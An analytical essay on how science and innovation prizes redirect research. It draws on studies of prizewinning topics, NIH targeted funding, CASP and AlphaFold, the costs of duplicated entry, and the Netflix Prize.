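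A separate part of the dissertation looked at the direction of research. Participants had written up their work for a special issue of a scientific journal, and Sigurdson took the papers they cited there as a sample of the knowledge the contest had drawn on. The sample included only papers published before DARPA announced the prize, to avoid counting research done in response to it. Sigurdson then compared later citations to these papers with citations to other robotics papers from the same period. Citations to the sampled papers rose by 18% relative to the others, and by 36% when the comparison included only journal articles, but the margins of error were very large.

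Sigurdson suggests that a prize can help a field identify its best ideas, because everybody can see which approaches work. That is plausible, and the 2005 race was an unusually clear test. But the result concerns attention to older papers, not whether researchers changed topic. A roboticist may cite a paper on terrain mapping because Stanley made it famous and still continue the same project. The participants also chose those papers after the race, when they knew what had been useful, and useful papers tend to gain citations with or without a prize.

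### What happens to a topic after a recognition prize

Recognition prizes provide far more data because there are so many of them. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) covers 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin, Ma and Uzzi linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

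For each of these topics they found five others in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown in the same way beforehand. They compared topics on six measures: papers, citations, the citation record of the topic's leading scientists, the number of researchers continuing in the topic, the number of newcomers, and the number of highly cited scientists from across the discipline who were working on it. The comparison covered the year of the prize and each of the ten years before it. To judge how far apart two topics were, they calculated

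distance = average of (log Y₁ − log Y₂)²,

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two topics' values on one measure in one year, and the average runs over all six measures and eleven years. Logarithms make the comparison proportional, so 100 papers against 110 counts as the same gap as 1,000 against 1,100. A computer then picked five close matches for each topic so that, taken together, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference on any measure in any year before the prize.

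After the prize the groups separated. The gap appeared in the first year and was still widening at the tenth.

| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with their matches after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Newcomers to the topic | 37% more |
| Researchers continuing in the topic | 55% more |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47% more |

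About 46% of the newcomers were publishing for the first time. The rest had published before on other subjects, so the growth included both people starting their careers and established researchers switching or branching out. No large study comes closer to separating the forms of redirection, but the data can't show how much of their earlier work the established researchers gave up.

Growth also varied a good deal between topics, with about 60% of the prizewinning ones growing faster than their own matches. Whether a prize carried money made only a modest difference. Growth was more strongly related to how recent the winning work was.

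Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal. Caution is justified because prize committees may choose topics that are about to grow. Their members hear about unpublished results, referee grant applications and know which subjects their best students are choosing. Suppose two chemistry topics each produce 100 papers a year and have been growing at 5%, but a laboratory in one of them has just built an instrument that will make experiments much easier. The committee members know this, but the publication counts do not yet reflect it. If the committee gives that topic the prize, the matching procedure will treat the two topics as equivalent, and the prize will appear to have caused the faster growth that follows.

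The committee could have picked faster-growing topics without remarkable foresight. For a 40% gap to open over ten years, the prizewinning topic would need to grow only about 3.4% a year faster than the unmatched one, or about 8.6% a year if the unmatched topic grew at 5%. The gap's early start is also some reason to doubt that the prize caused all of it. In many fields a study takes more than a year to carry out and publish, so at least some of the extra papers in the first year must have been under way before the prize.

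Jin and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that grant money drove the growth. For 2,853 topics with funding records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they found that prizewinning topics received no more NIH money than their matches before the prize, and that their funding stayed flat afterwards. This makes the funding explanation less likely, but committees may still have predicted the growth. Testing that would require prizes that went to topics partly by accident, for example because a committee was split and the chair had to choose between two finalists.

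Even if recognition prizes do cause topics to grow, inducement prizes may work differently. Young scientists learn from a recognition prize that important people admire a subject, and there is still plenty left to discover in it. But an inducement prize is offered for solving a specific problem, and once someone has solved it, the reason for working on it may disappear.

### What a scientist needs before changing topic

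Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. This is push funding, but as with a prize, the funder chooses the subject and scientists decide whether to respond. Myers looked at who applied to each competition, how much money it offered, and how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work. If scientists readily applied for well-funded but unfamiliar topics, that would suggest they could change direction easily.

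Researchers mostly did not change direction. Whether they applied depended far more on how close the topic was to their past work than on the size of the fund. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Even scientists whose work was fairly close to the topic usually did not apply.

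Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to take on a project 30% different from earlier work, which is more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers calls qualitatively small, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Together, these figures imply a rise from about $330,000 to about $1.33 million a year.

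Suppose a funder wants 20 biology laboratories to make the 30% change, and offers a prize instead of grants. The laboratories are equally good and one of them is sure to win. Each has a one-in-twenty chance, so for each to expect $4 million the purse must be

20 × $4 million = $80 million.

If each laboratory also expected $3.5 million in publicity, later grants and other benefits from taking part, the prize money would need to add only $0.5 million in expected value, and a purse of $10 million would be enough. The non-cash benefits that made the Ansari prize attractive matter even more when entrants must leave their own field.

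The example treats a dollar of prize money as equal to a dollar of grant money, but a grant is safer and must be spent on research, while a prize winner can usually spend the money on anything. A scientist might prefer either. Myers' figures also come from established biomedical researchers, who have spent years building laboratories around particular techniques. A programmer may find it much easier to switch problems.

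Myers compared scientists whose applications were of equal quality but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers moved closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a typical large NIH grant. Jin and colleagues found a decade of growth, but they measured topics, which can keep growing while individual researchers leave if new ones arrive. The two studies may also differ because prize committees chose topics that were going to grow anyway.

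Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) finds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants tend to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra expense. But the difficulty of changing direction helps to explain who wins contests. Thrun needed only a modest change to enter the Grand Challenge, and a $2 million prize could plausibly have helped to persuade him. The same prize would have done little to persuade a database specialist who didn't already want to build a robot.

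### CASP, a contest without a cash prize

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence. In the early 1990s many researchers said their programs could do this, but they often tested the programs on proteins whose shapes they already knew.

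In 1994 John Moult, a computational biologist, and colleagues set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, as a fair test of methods for predicting protein shapes. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published. They release the sequences, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the real shapes. CASP pays no prize money. The best groups get a ranking, an invitation to speak at the CASP meeting and the chance to describe their methods in a journal.

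About 35 groups took part in the first round of CASP, and by 2002 there were around 200. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, first entered in 2018 and won with a system called AlphaFold. Two years later, a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on CASP's main measure of accuracy, where scores above about 90 are comparable with laboratory results. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

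CASP was unusually easy to enter. A team of programmers needed no laboratory, since the organisers supplied the test and a public database supplied well over 100,000 known structures to learn from. CASP also let newcomers get a result that biologists would believe. DeepMind was known for programs that played board games, and without a blind test few biologists would have accepted its claim that it could predict the shapes of proteins. In terms of the entry condition, CASP offered no prize money but made competing easier and doing well more valuable.

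It is uncertain how much CASP redirected research. Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since his student days, and DeepMind could have tested its program on newly published structures without a contest. DeepMind also relied on a database built through decades of publicly funded laboratory work, much as the Grand Challenge had drawn on academic robotics. CASP's effect on the other entrants is clearer. After AlphaFold's success in 2018 and 2020, groups that had spent years refining older approaches adopted deep learning. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, a leading entrant for two decades, built its own system in 2021 using ideas from DeepMind's presentation at CASP.

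Once AlphaFold could predict most single proteins well, the organisers dropped some of the contest's categories for the 2022 round and added others, including the shapes of RNA molecules, which are chemically quite different from proteins. Forty-two groups submitted RNA predictions even though there was no cash prize, though several of the best came from laboratories that already specialised in RNA.

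## What the effort costs: displaced work and duplicated work

The 42 groups that predicted RNA shapes for CASP in 2022 could have spent the time on other research. This displaced work is a loss caused by the contest, although nobody records it as an expense. A contest can also waste effort when many teams attempt the same problem and a few would have been enough.

### The diversion argument

Anton Howes, a historian of invention, argues in Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) that drawing innovators' attention to one problem means drawing it away from another. His argument can be set out in steps:

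1. In the short run, few people are able to do the research.
2. Most serious entrants come from among those people.
3. Without the prize, they would have done other valuable work.
4. Society therefore gains only the difference between the value of the work they do for the prize and the value of the work they give up.

Suppose a prize leads twenty engineers to spend a year on a better battery, and their work is worth $12 million to society. If they would otherwise have done $9 million worth of work on water purification, the net gain is $3 million. If the water purification work would have been worth $15 million, the prize has caused a net loss of $3 million, even though it produced a better battery.

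The entry condition does not prevent this. A team compares the prize with what its other projects would earn it, and innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, by the Nordhaus estimate that Kalil cites. At that rate, a project that would have earned a team $100,000 might have been worth about $4.5 million to society, but the team has a reason to consider only the $100,000.

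Howes finds no evidence that announcing a prize turns ordinary people into innovators. He thinks the vast majority of winners were already working on other problems. He accepts that prizes in general may make invention look like a viable career, but he expects one more prize in a crowded field to add very little.

### Who enters and what they give up

The claim that few people can do the research is most plausible in fields where training takes years, such as structural biology, because a prize cannot quickly produce new researchers. But people who can already do the work may have spare time. Some entrants to the spaceflight contests were volunteers or took part in their free time, so they may have given up more leisure than research. Over a decade, a field can also train new people. Nearly half of the newcomers that Jin and colleagues counted were publishing for the first time, though many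 of them would presumably have become scientists anyway and done their first research on something else.

Not all entrants come from this small group. Most of the Ansari teams came from outside the industry, although an experienced aircraft company won. Outsiders do sometimes win, and they are often experts in another subject. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems on an online contest platform and found that people were more likely to succeed when their own field was distant from the problem. This is a good reason to open a contest to other disciplines, but a chemist who solves a biology problem still spends that time away from chemistry.

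The value of the displaced work is hardest to judge, because nobody keeps a record of the projects that researchers didn't start. Less may be lost when an engineer leaves a crowded field, where a colleague would soon do much the same work, than when one of the five people in the world who study a rare disease turns to something else. Some projects are only postponed. The professors who entered the 2005 Grand Challenge went on to publish more than Sigurdson's control group, which is some evidence against a large and lasting loss of other work.

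Like a prize, a grant for battery research takes engineers away from other work, such as water purification. But a grant to one team displaces only that team's work, whereas a prize that attracts eight teams displaces the work of all eight, usually to get one winning result.

Diversion is therefore a stronger argument for choosing the topic carefully than for avoiding prizes. Howes himself recommends prizes for problems that existing institutions neglect. His examples include rigorous studies of the medical effects of green tea and activated charcoal, which no drug company will fund because nobody can patent the substances. The first good study of a neglected treatment could easily be worth more than the tenth study of a popular one. In biology, Myers' work on switching costs suggests that a modest prize would persuade few established researchers to change topics, so it would displace little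 of their current work but also produce little new work from them.

### Evidence from patents

Evidence against the diversion argument comes mainly from nineteenth-century patents. After juries at the 1851 Crystal Palace Exhibition in London gave prizes to the best exhibits, US patenting rose by 40% for prizewinning technologies compared with other exhibits. A comparison with technologies that *Scientific American* had described on its front page suggests that publicity was an important reason.

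A relative increase of this kind is encouraging, but it could also come from inventors switching from other technologies to the prizewinning ones. Imagine that each group had 100 patents a year before the exhibition. If inventors switched until the numbers were 117 and 83, the prizewinners would have about 40% more patents than the rest, but the total would still be 200. Some of the growth that Jin and colleagues found in prizewinning topics may likewise have drawn work away from other topics.

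The English agricultural shows allow a more direct test, because Brunt and colleagues could follow individual inventors. Between 1856 and 1872, 705 people entered the competitions. Of the 454 who entered more than once, 95 switched categories of machinery. If the prizes had worked by pulling inventors out of other categories, inventors should have been more likely to switch when a category offered a prize. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of this, either among entrants or among the wider group of people who patented farm machinery.

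Brunt and colleagues tracked switching only within agricultural technology. Their study is good evidence that the prizes did not merely move inventors from ploughs to reapers, but it can't settle whether agriculture gained inventors that other industries lost. An inventor who gave up improving looms to build a reaping machine would have looked like a newcomer to farm machinery. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* therefore goes too far when it uses the study to support a general claim that prizes stimulate work on the chosen problem without reducing innovation elsewhere.

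### Less attention for a prizewinner's neighbours

A prize can also affect people who never thought of entering. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart examined what happened to research close to a winner's work after the award. They studied appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit that funds biomedical scientists chosen in open competitions. An appointment is one of the highest honours a US life scientist can receive in mid-career.

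The study began with 1,950 papers that 393 scientists had published shortly before their appointments. For each one, Reschke and colleagues used a government database to find earlier papers on closely related subjects, an average of 27 per paper. They paired each related paper with a randomly chosen paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue, and compared how citations to the two groups changed after the appointment.

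Neighbouring papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than expected from the comparison group. The two groups had followed almost identical trends before the appointment, and the gap between them kept widening afterwards. Papers that were at least seven years old at the time of the appointment did not lose citations, and neither did papers by people who had already worked with the winner.

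Reschke and colleagues suggest that other scientists came to see the area as the winner's territory and moved to other areas. Citations from papers on closely related subjects fell more than two and a half times as much as citations from papers on more distant subjects. The papers that still cited a neighbour also shared fewer subject keywords with it, as would happen if their authors were keeping some distance from the winner. Prestige may not be the only reason, since the institute also gave the winner money, and a rival might avoid competing with a better-funded laboratory.

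These results and Jin and colleagues' finding that topics grow after a prize can both be true. Jin and colleagues counted new papers on whole topics, while these results track citations to neighbouring papers, which were all written before the award and concerned a much narrower subject. A topic could attract newcomers who avoid the winner's exact problem and cite the winner instead of the neighbours. The effect also varied with how well known the field was, and in roughly the least-cited fifth to third of fields, an appointment increased citations to neighbouring papers. A funder who wants to draw attention to an obscure subject therefore has less reason to worry about neighbouring papers losing citations than one who gives a prize in a famous field.

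Fewer citations do not necessarily mean less research, and an appointment of this kind is closer to a recognition prize than an inducement prize.

### Why too many teams enter

Duplication is easiest to see in a simple case. A funder offers a $10 million prize for a result that is worth $10 million to society. Competing costs each team $1 million, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. If several teams succeed, the funder gives the whole prize to one of them at random. The teams care only about the money.

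With n teams, the chance that they all fail is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Since the teams are equally good, each can expect to win

$10 million × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ n.

Teams keep entering as long as their expected winnings cover their $1 million cost. With eight teams, each expects to win $1.04 million on average. A ninth would reduce that to $0.96 million, so eight enter.

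The purse itself makes no difference to the best number for society, because it only moves money from the funder to the winner. What matters is how much each additional team adds to the chance of getting the result. A team makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so the nth team adds

$10 million × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

The first team adds $2 million, the second $1.6 million, the third $1.28 million and the fourth $1.02 million. A fifth would add $0.82 million, which is less than it costs, so four teams would be best.

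So far, the example has ignored displaced work. If each team also gives up work that would have been worth $0.5 million to other people, each entry costs society $1.5 million. The second team is still worth having, but the third is not, so two teams would be best. Eight teams still enter, because they do not bear the extra cost.

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the last team | Each team's expected winnings | Net benefit to society | Net benefit after displaced work |
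|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $1.00 million | $0.50 million |
| 2 | 36% | $1.60 million | $1.80 million | $1.60 million | $0.60 million |
| 3 | 49% | $1.28 million | $1.63 million | $1.88 million | $0.38 million |
| 4 | 59% | $1.02 million | $1.48 million | $1.90 million | −$0.10 million |
| 5 | 67% | $0.82 million | $1.34 million | $1.72 million | −$0.78 million |
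| 8 | 83% | $0.42 million | $1.04 million | $0.32 million | −$3.68 million |

The eighth team enters because it expects to win $1.04 million, but it adds only $0.42 million to the expected value of the result. The other $0.62 million comes out of its rivals' expected winnings. Economists call this a common pool problem, by analogy with fishing boats that catch fish other boats would have caught. Once the example includes displaced work, the prize leaves society $3.68 million worse off than no prize would, even though it has an 83% chance of producing a winner.

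The funder could avoid much of the waste by offering less. A purse of $7 million would attract four teams, and one of $6 million would attract two. So a purse equal to the value of the result can be too large when anyone may enter.

The opposite problem, too few teams, arises when the result is worth far more than the purse. If the result were worth $50 million and the purse were still $10 million, the ideal number of teams would be eleven, or nine after allowing for displaced work, so eight would be too few. For a goal that important, paying many teams to attempt the same thing may be a good use of money.

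The example also assumes that each team's success is independent of the others'. This is closer to true when the teams try different methods. If they all rely on the same idea, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and at the extreme eight teams have no better chance than one. On the other hand, the example ignores the value of what losing teams learn and of getting the result sooner. It also leaves out publicity and other private benefits, which could attract more than eight teams.

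### Limits on entry

In the example, every team spends $1 million however many rivals it has. Real teams can try less hard when a contest is crowded. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models a contest in which equally able researchers compete for a fixed prize, which goes to whoever finds the innovation most valuable to the funder. In the model, each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows, so letting everyone enter is not the best policy.

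A drop in effort can cancel the benefit of extra teams. Four teams that each have a 20% chance of success give the funder a 59% chance of a result. If doubling the field to eight halves each team's chance to 10%, the funder's chance falls to 57%, and the funder has twice as many teams to judge.

More recent theory has qualified the link between the number of rivals and effort. If each attempt takes few resources, one more rival can at first make researchers more ambitious, because a mediocre result is less likely to win. But as more rivals enter, researchers become less likely to win, which eventually discourages them.

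Challenge Works describes two remedies that follow from Taylor's model, an entry fee and a shortlist. In the worked example, a fee of $400,000 would reduce the field from eight teams to four. But a fee also keeps out promising teams without money, and a shortlist requires the funder to judge in advance who is promising, which a prize was supposed to make unnecessary. The Royal Agricultural Society of England used a gentler fee, charging non-members to enter its shows but refunding them if the machine was genuinely new, even if it didn't work.

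The case for open contests is strongest when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1418 the authorities in Florence invited anyone to propose a way to build the cathedral's dome, and they chose a design by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. In 2000 the mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help in finding gold at a disappointing mine in Ontario. More than 1,400 people took part, and the contest led to 44 new productive targets. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses both cases to illustrate open contests, which most economic theory had advised against. In some of the models it reviews, the ideal number of contestants is two.

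Boudreau and colleagues analysed 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The contests covered only 645 problems, and separate groups tackled the same problem at the same time, so they could compare large and small groups without differences in difficulty affecting the result. They also had a measure of each programmer's skill and a score for every entry, including the losing ones.

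Adding competitors lowered scores across the whole group, as Taylor's argument would predict. But on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, which Boudreau and colleagues treated as more uncertain, it raised the best score, partly because extra competitors discouraged the others less on these problems.

More competition may not discourage the strongest contestants. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 contests and found that most did worse as competition increased, while the most skilled did better. A funder who expects one of a few excellent teams to win may therefore lose little by opening the contest to many entrants.

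TopCoder is useful for measuring scores but not waste, because a few more programmers competing on a short problem use very little of society's time. One more entrant in a spacecraft contest may spend millions of dollars. Extra entrants have been found to improve the best result on uncertain problems, but this does not establish that the improvement is worth the resources they use. In the worked example, the fifth team also raises the chance of success, but the increase is worth less than the $1 million the team spends.

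The funder of an expensive contest could get some of the benefit of open entry by letting anyone submit a short proposal or a small test result, then inviting a few entrants with different approaches to build the full version. This would avoid most of the duplicated spending, provided the early stage was a reasonable guide to who would do well later.

### Why entrants keep their findings secret

Two teams competing for a single prize could each have half of a working battery. One has a good electrode but an electrolyte that breaks down, and the other has a stable electrolyte but a poor electrode. Together they could finish the battery in a month, but neither wants to share its half first, because the other team might then use it to win.

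Teams competing for a prize also have a reason to keep their failures secret. A team that spends $300,000 discovering that a promising material does not work could save seven other teams the same expense by telling them. But that would free their money for better ideas and reduce its own chance of winning. If it keeps the result secret, all eight teams may pay to learn the same thing.

Even without prizes, scientists race to publish first, and many keep their results to themselves until a paper is ready. They usually have to explain their methods eventually to get credit, but a company that loses a contest may have no reason to explain anything, especially if it hopes to sell its technology.

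A funder can reduce the problem by making disclosure part of the contest. CASP's best groups describe their methods after every round, which let David Baker's laboratory learn from DeepMind. The Royal Agricultural Society published detailed reports on the machines it tested and let inventors inspect the larger manufacturers' machines. Such disclosure comes too late to prevent duplication during a contest, but it can help entrants avoid repeating mistakes in the next one. Entrants will accept disclosure more readily if they can apply for patents first.

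The funder must also decide whether to announce a success as soon as it happens. The choice is complicated when nobody knows whether the goal is possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is. If so, each of two firms has a 50% chance of succeeding in each year it works, at a cost of $1 million a year. The contest offers $10 million and lasts two years.

In an open contest, the funder announces any success at once and gives the whole prize to the first firm to succeed. If both firms succeed in the same year, the funder chooses between them at random. If a year passes without an announcement, both firms know that neither has succeeded, and the chance that the goal is possible falls from 50% to 20%. A firm that continued alone would have a 10% chance of winning $10 million in the second year, which is just enough to cover its cost. If its rival also continued, its expected winnings would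 be $750,000, which is less than its cost, so neither firm gains by continuing.

The funder could instead keep the results secret until the end and divide the prize equally among all who have succeeded by then. A firm that fails in the first year does not know whether its rival has succeeded, so it still thinks there is a 33% chance that the goal is possible. It may have to share the prize, but its expected winnings from another year's work are about $1.04 million, so it continues. The chance that at least one firm succeeds over the two years rises from 37.5% to about 47%.

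The funder has to change both rules together. If it kept successes secret but still paid only the first firm, each firm would worry that it had already lost. If it announced successes but still divided the prize, the other firm would learn that the goal was possible and have more reason to repeat the work for a half share. In theory, paying the whole prize to the first firm to succeed and announcing the success immediately is better than changing only one rule, but under some conditions combining secrecy with equal sharing is better still.

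This arrangement is designed to make success more likely, partly by accepting more duplication. A firm may spend its second year producing something its rival already has. The arrangement also doesn't help the two battery teams, who need to exchange methods as well as news of success. The funder would help them more by letting entrants merge and divide the prize money as they choose.

### One large prize or several smaller ones

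The Thermo Fisher contest on sharing medical equipment in Mexico was set up partly to compare giving the whole purse to one winner with dividing it by rank. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, randomly assigned its 184 participants to two versions with the same $15,000 purse. The best entry won everything in one version, while the top ten entries won prizes from $6,000 down to $600 in the other. About half the participants had signed up in teams and the rest alone.

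Participants had 54 hours to design a software product, and about a third of the individuals and teams in each version submitted an entry. Industry experts ranked entries from the single-prize version almost 25% higher for novelty, a statistically significant difference. They also ranked them about 15% higher overall, but that difference could easily have been chance. A plausible explanation is that a safe, competent entry can come sixth but rarely first, so a single prize gives people a reason to try something unusual.

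The experiment had only 42 submissions, and the single-prize entries did significantly better on only one of five criteria, novelty. Graff Zivin and Lyons had expected an effect on novelty beforehand, which makes a chance result less likely. But a novel entry isn't necessarily useful, and results from a weekend of software design may not apply to years of laboratory work.

Some accounts of the experiment overstate its findings. The published paper reports no evidence that risk-takers did better under the single prize, although Challenge Works says the prize worked especially well for them. The estimated effect on novelty was larger for teams than for individuals, but the samples were too small to establish that the effects differed, so the experiment does not support Challenge Works's claim that almost all of the extra novelty came from teams.

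Most participants in both versions, including the winner of the $15,000, told the researchers that they would have preferred several prizes. Their preference would matter if the funder wanted them to enter again. In an online experiment and an analysis of 260 contests on an innovation platform, Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) also found that a single prize produced more novel ideas in a one-off contest. But in a series of contests, people who had won nothing in the first put less effort into the next and had less innovative ideas. A funder planning an annual contest could offer a large first prize for novelty and smaller prizes for other good entries, so that more people have a reason to try again the following year.

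## When the winner meets the target and misses the purpose: the Netflix Prize

A contest can attract thousands of capable entrants, waste little of their time and still produce a winning entry that the funder does not use. In October 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its predictions of how customers would rate films. A team met the target in 2009 and Netflix paid, but it never put the winning system into service.

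Netflix wanted to recommend films well enough that customers would keep paying for the service, but the target it set for the prize was a lower prediction error on a fixed set of old ratings. Every inducement prize has some gap between its purpose and its target, because a purpose is usually too vague or too slow to measure directly.

A prize for the fastest bicycle can miss its purpose in several ways. The rules may leave out qualities that matter, so the winner is fast but breaks when it hits a pothole. Entrants may also tune their work to the test. If they know the judges will use a smooth indoor track, they can fit tyres that are slow on a real road, and then even the measured speed is misleading. Or the purpose may change during the contest because the funder decides to sell scooters instead.

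### The data and the score

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Each record had a customer number, a film, a date and a rating from one to five stars. For another 2.8 million ratings, Netflix gave entrants everything except the stars, which they had to predict.

It scored the predictions by root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²).

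Suppose a customer gives four films 4, 3, 5 and 2 stars, and a program predicts 3.5, 3, 4 and 3. The errors are 0.5, 0, 1 and 1 stars, and their squares are 0.25, 0, 1 and 1. The squares average 0.5625, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 0.75 stars. Squaring makes large misses count for more. A program that got three films exactly right and missed the fourth by two stars would have a worse RMSE of 1 star, although its errors add up to 2 stars instead of 2.5.

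Netflix's own program, Cinematch, had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the ratings that would decide the prize. A 10% improvement meant reaching 0.8572, so entrants were trying to reduce the error by less than a tenth of a star.

### Keeping entrants from tuning to the test

Netflix divided the hidden ratings into two halves of about 1.4 million each and did not tell entrants which ratings were in which half. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on one half, the quiz set. Scores on the other half, the test set, decided the prize, and nobody outside Netflix saw them during the contest.

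The division was necessary because teams could submit new predictions every day. A team that submits 100 slightly different versions and keeps the best will owe some of its lead to luck with those particular ratings. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, note that more entries make it more likely that someone solves the problem but weaken the statistical evidence for any one entry. By the end of the Netflix contest, 5,169 teams had made 44,014 submissions.

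The final scores suggest that the precaution worked. The winning team's RMSE was slightly higher on the test set (0.8567) than on the quiz set (0.8554), but so was Cinematch's. The team's improvement over Cinematch was therefore almost the same on both sets, at 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the test set. If the team had tuned its system heavily to the leaderboard, its improvement would have been much smaller on the test set.

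Hiding half the ratings could not protect Netflix against flaws that the two halves shared. Both halves were star ratings from the same customers, and Netflix scored both by RMSE. An entry could do equally well on each half and still be of little use to the company.

### How the teams reduced the error

A team beat Cinematch within a week. The most useful single method turned out to be matrix factorisation, which gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers. As a University of Edinburgh course note explains, one number might correspond to romance. It would be high for customers who like romantic films and high for films that are romantic. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

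prediction = overall average + customer's adjustment + film's adjustment + sum of (customer's number × film's number).

Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, this customer tends to rate 0.1 higher than others and this film tends to get 0.2 more than others. The customer scores 1.0 for romance and −0.5 for action, and the film scores 0.6 and 0.4. The prediction is

3.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 + (1.0 × 0.6) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 4.3 stars.

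Nobody has to label the romantic films for the program. It starts with arbitrary numbers, compares its predictions with known ratings, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. An entrant who called himself Simon Funk published a fast way of doing this on his blog. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's 2013 insider account of Netflix's recommendation system, describes the post as one of the contest's most interesting findings.

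The other especially successful method was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that Salakhutdinov and colleagues adapted to film ratings. It was slightly less accurate than matrix factorisation, but it made different mistakes, so combining the two gave better predictions than either alone.

The benefit of combining programs depends on how far their errors agree. If n programs each have an RMSE of r, and the correlation between any two programs' errors is ρ, the average of their predictions has an RMSE of about

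r × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

According to Amatriain, matrix factorisation alone had an RMSE of 0.8914, the Boltzmann machine 0.8990 and a blend of the two 0.88. If the blend gave them equal weight, these scores imply that their errors had a correlation of about 0.93. Adding more programs of the same quality and with the same correlation could lower the RMSE only to about 0.865, still above the 0.8563 needed on the quiz set. Teams therefore needed programs that were more accurate or had less correlated errors, and they also looked for better ways to combine them. Jahrer, Töscher and Legenstein, in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender System*, found that a simple weighted average was not the best method.

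The table shows how the scores fell.

| Program | RMSE on the quiz set | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | 10.8% worse |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Blend of those two | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| 2007 progress prize winner | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| 2008 progress prize winner | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
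| Final winner, 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.09% |

Entrants made more than four-fifths of the total improvement in the first year and spent nearly two more years on the rest. Part of the difficulty was that people rate films inconsistently. Someone who gives a film four stars today might give it three next month, and no program can predict that change from past ratings. Amatriain writes that this limit on accuracy was fairly close to the 10% threshold, which may explain why the last gains took so much work.

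### The merging of teams and the near tie

The yearly progress prizes of $50,000 helped reduce the secrecy that affects many contests. To collect one, a team had to give Netflix its source code and publish a description of its method, which rivals could then build on. Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky, three researchers at the telephone company AT&T, won the first of these prizes in 2007 with a combination of 107 programs that had taken them more than 2,000 hours.

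Netflix also allowed teams to merge, and they had a strong reason to do so because two teams with similar scores could often improve on both scores by blending their predictions. The AT&T group joined an Austrian team to win the 2008 progress prize, and in 2009 they merged with a pair called Pragmatic Theory. The resulting seven-member team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the 10% threshold on 26 June that year.

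Under the rules, everyone else now had 30 days to do better. Several of the remaining teams combined as The Ensemble, and shortly before the deadline they passed the leaders on the quiz set, 0.8553 to 0.8554. On the test set the two teams tied at 0.8567, to the four decimal places that Netflix used. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

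Netflix chose a target that a computer could score, so nobody could dispute who had won the contest. But the target left out much of what made a recommendation system useful.

### What Netflix put to use

After the 2007 progress prize, Netflix's engineers examined the 107 programs and chose the two that performed best, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine. The entrants had written them to handle 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the programs could not adapt as customers added new ones. The engineers solved these problems and put both programs into service. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reported that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings at Netflix.

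Live Science's *How Prize Challenges Can Change the World* is therefore right that Netflix never used the winning algorithm, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Netflix got nothing from the contest. The blend of two programs was 7.5% better than Cinematch on the contest's measure, about three-quarters of the improvement that the final winner achieved with hundreds of programs. Netflix tested some of the 2009 system's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

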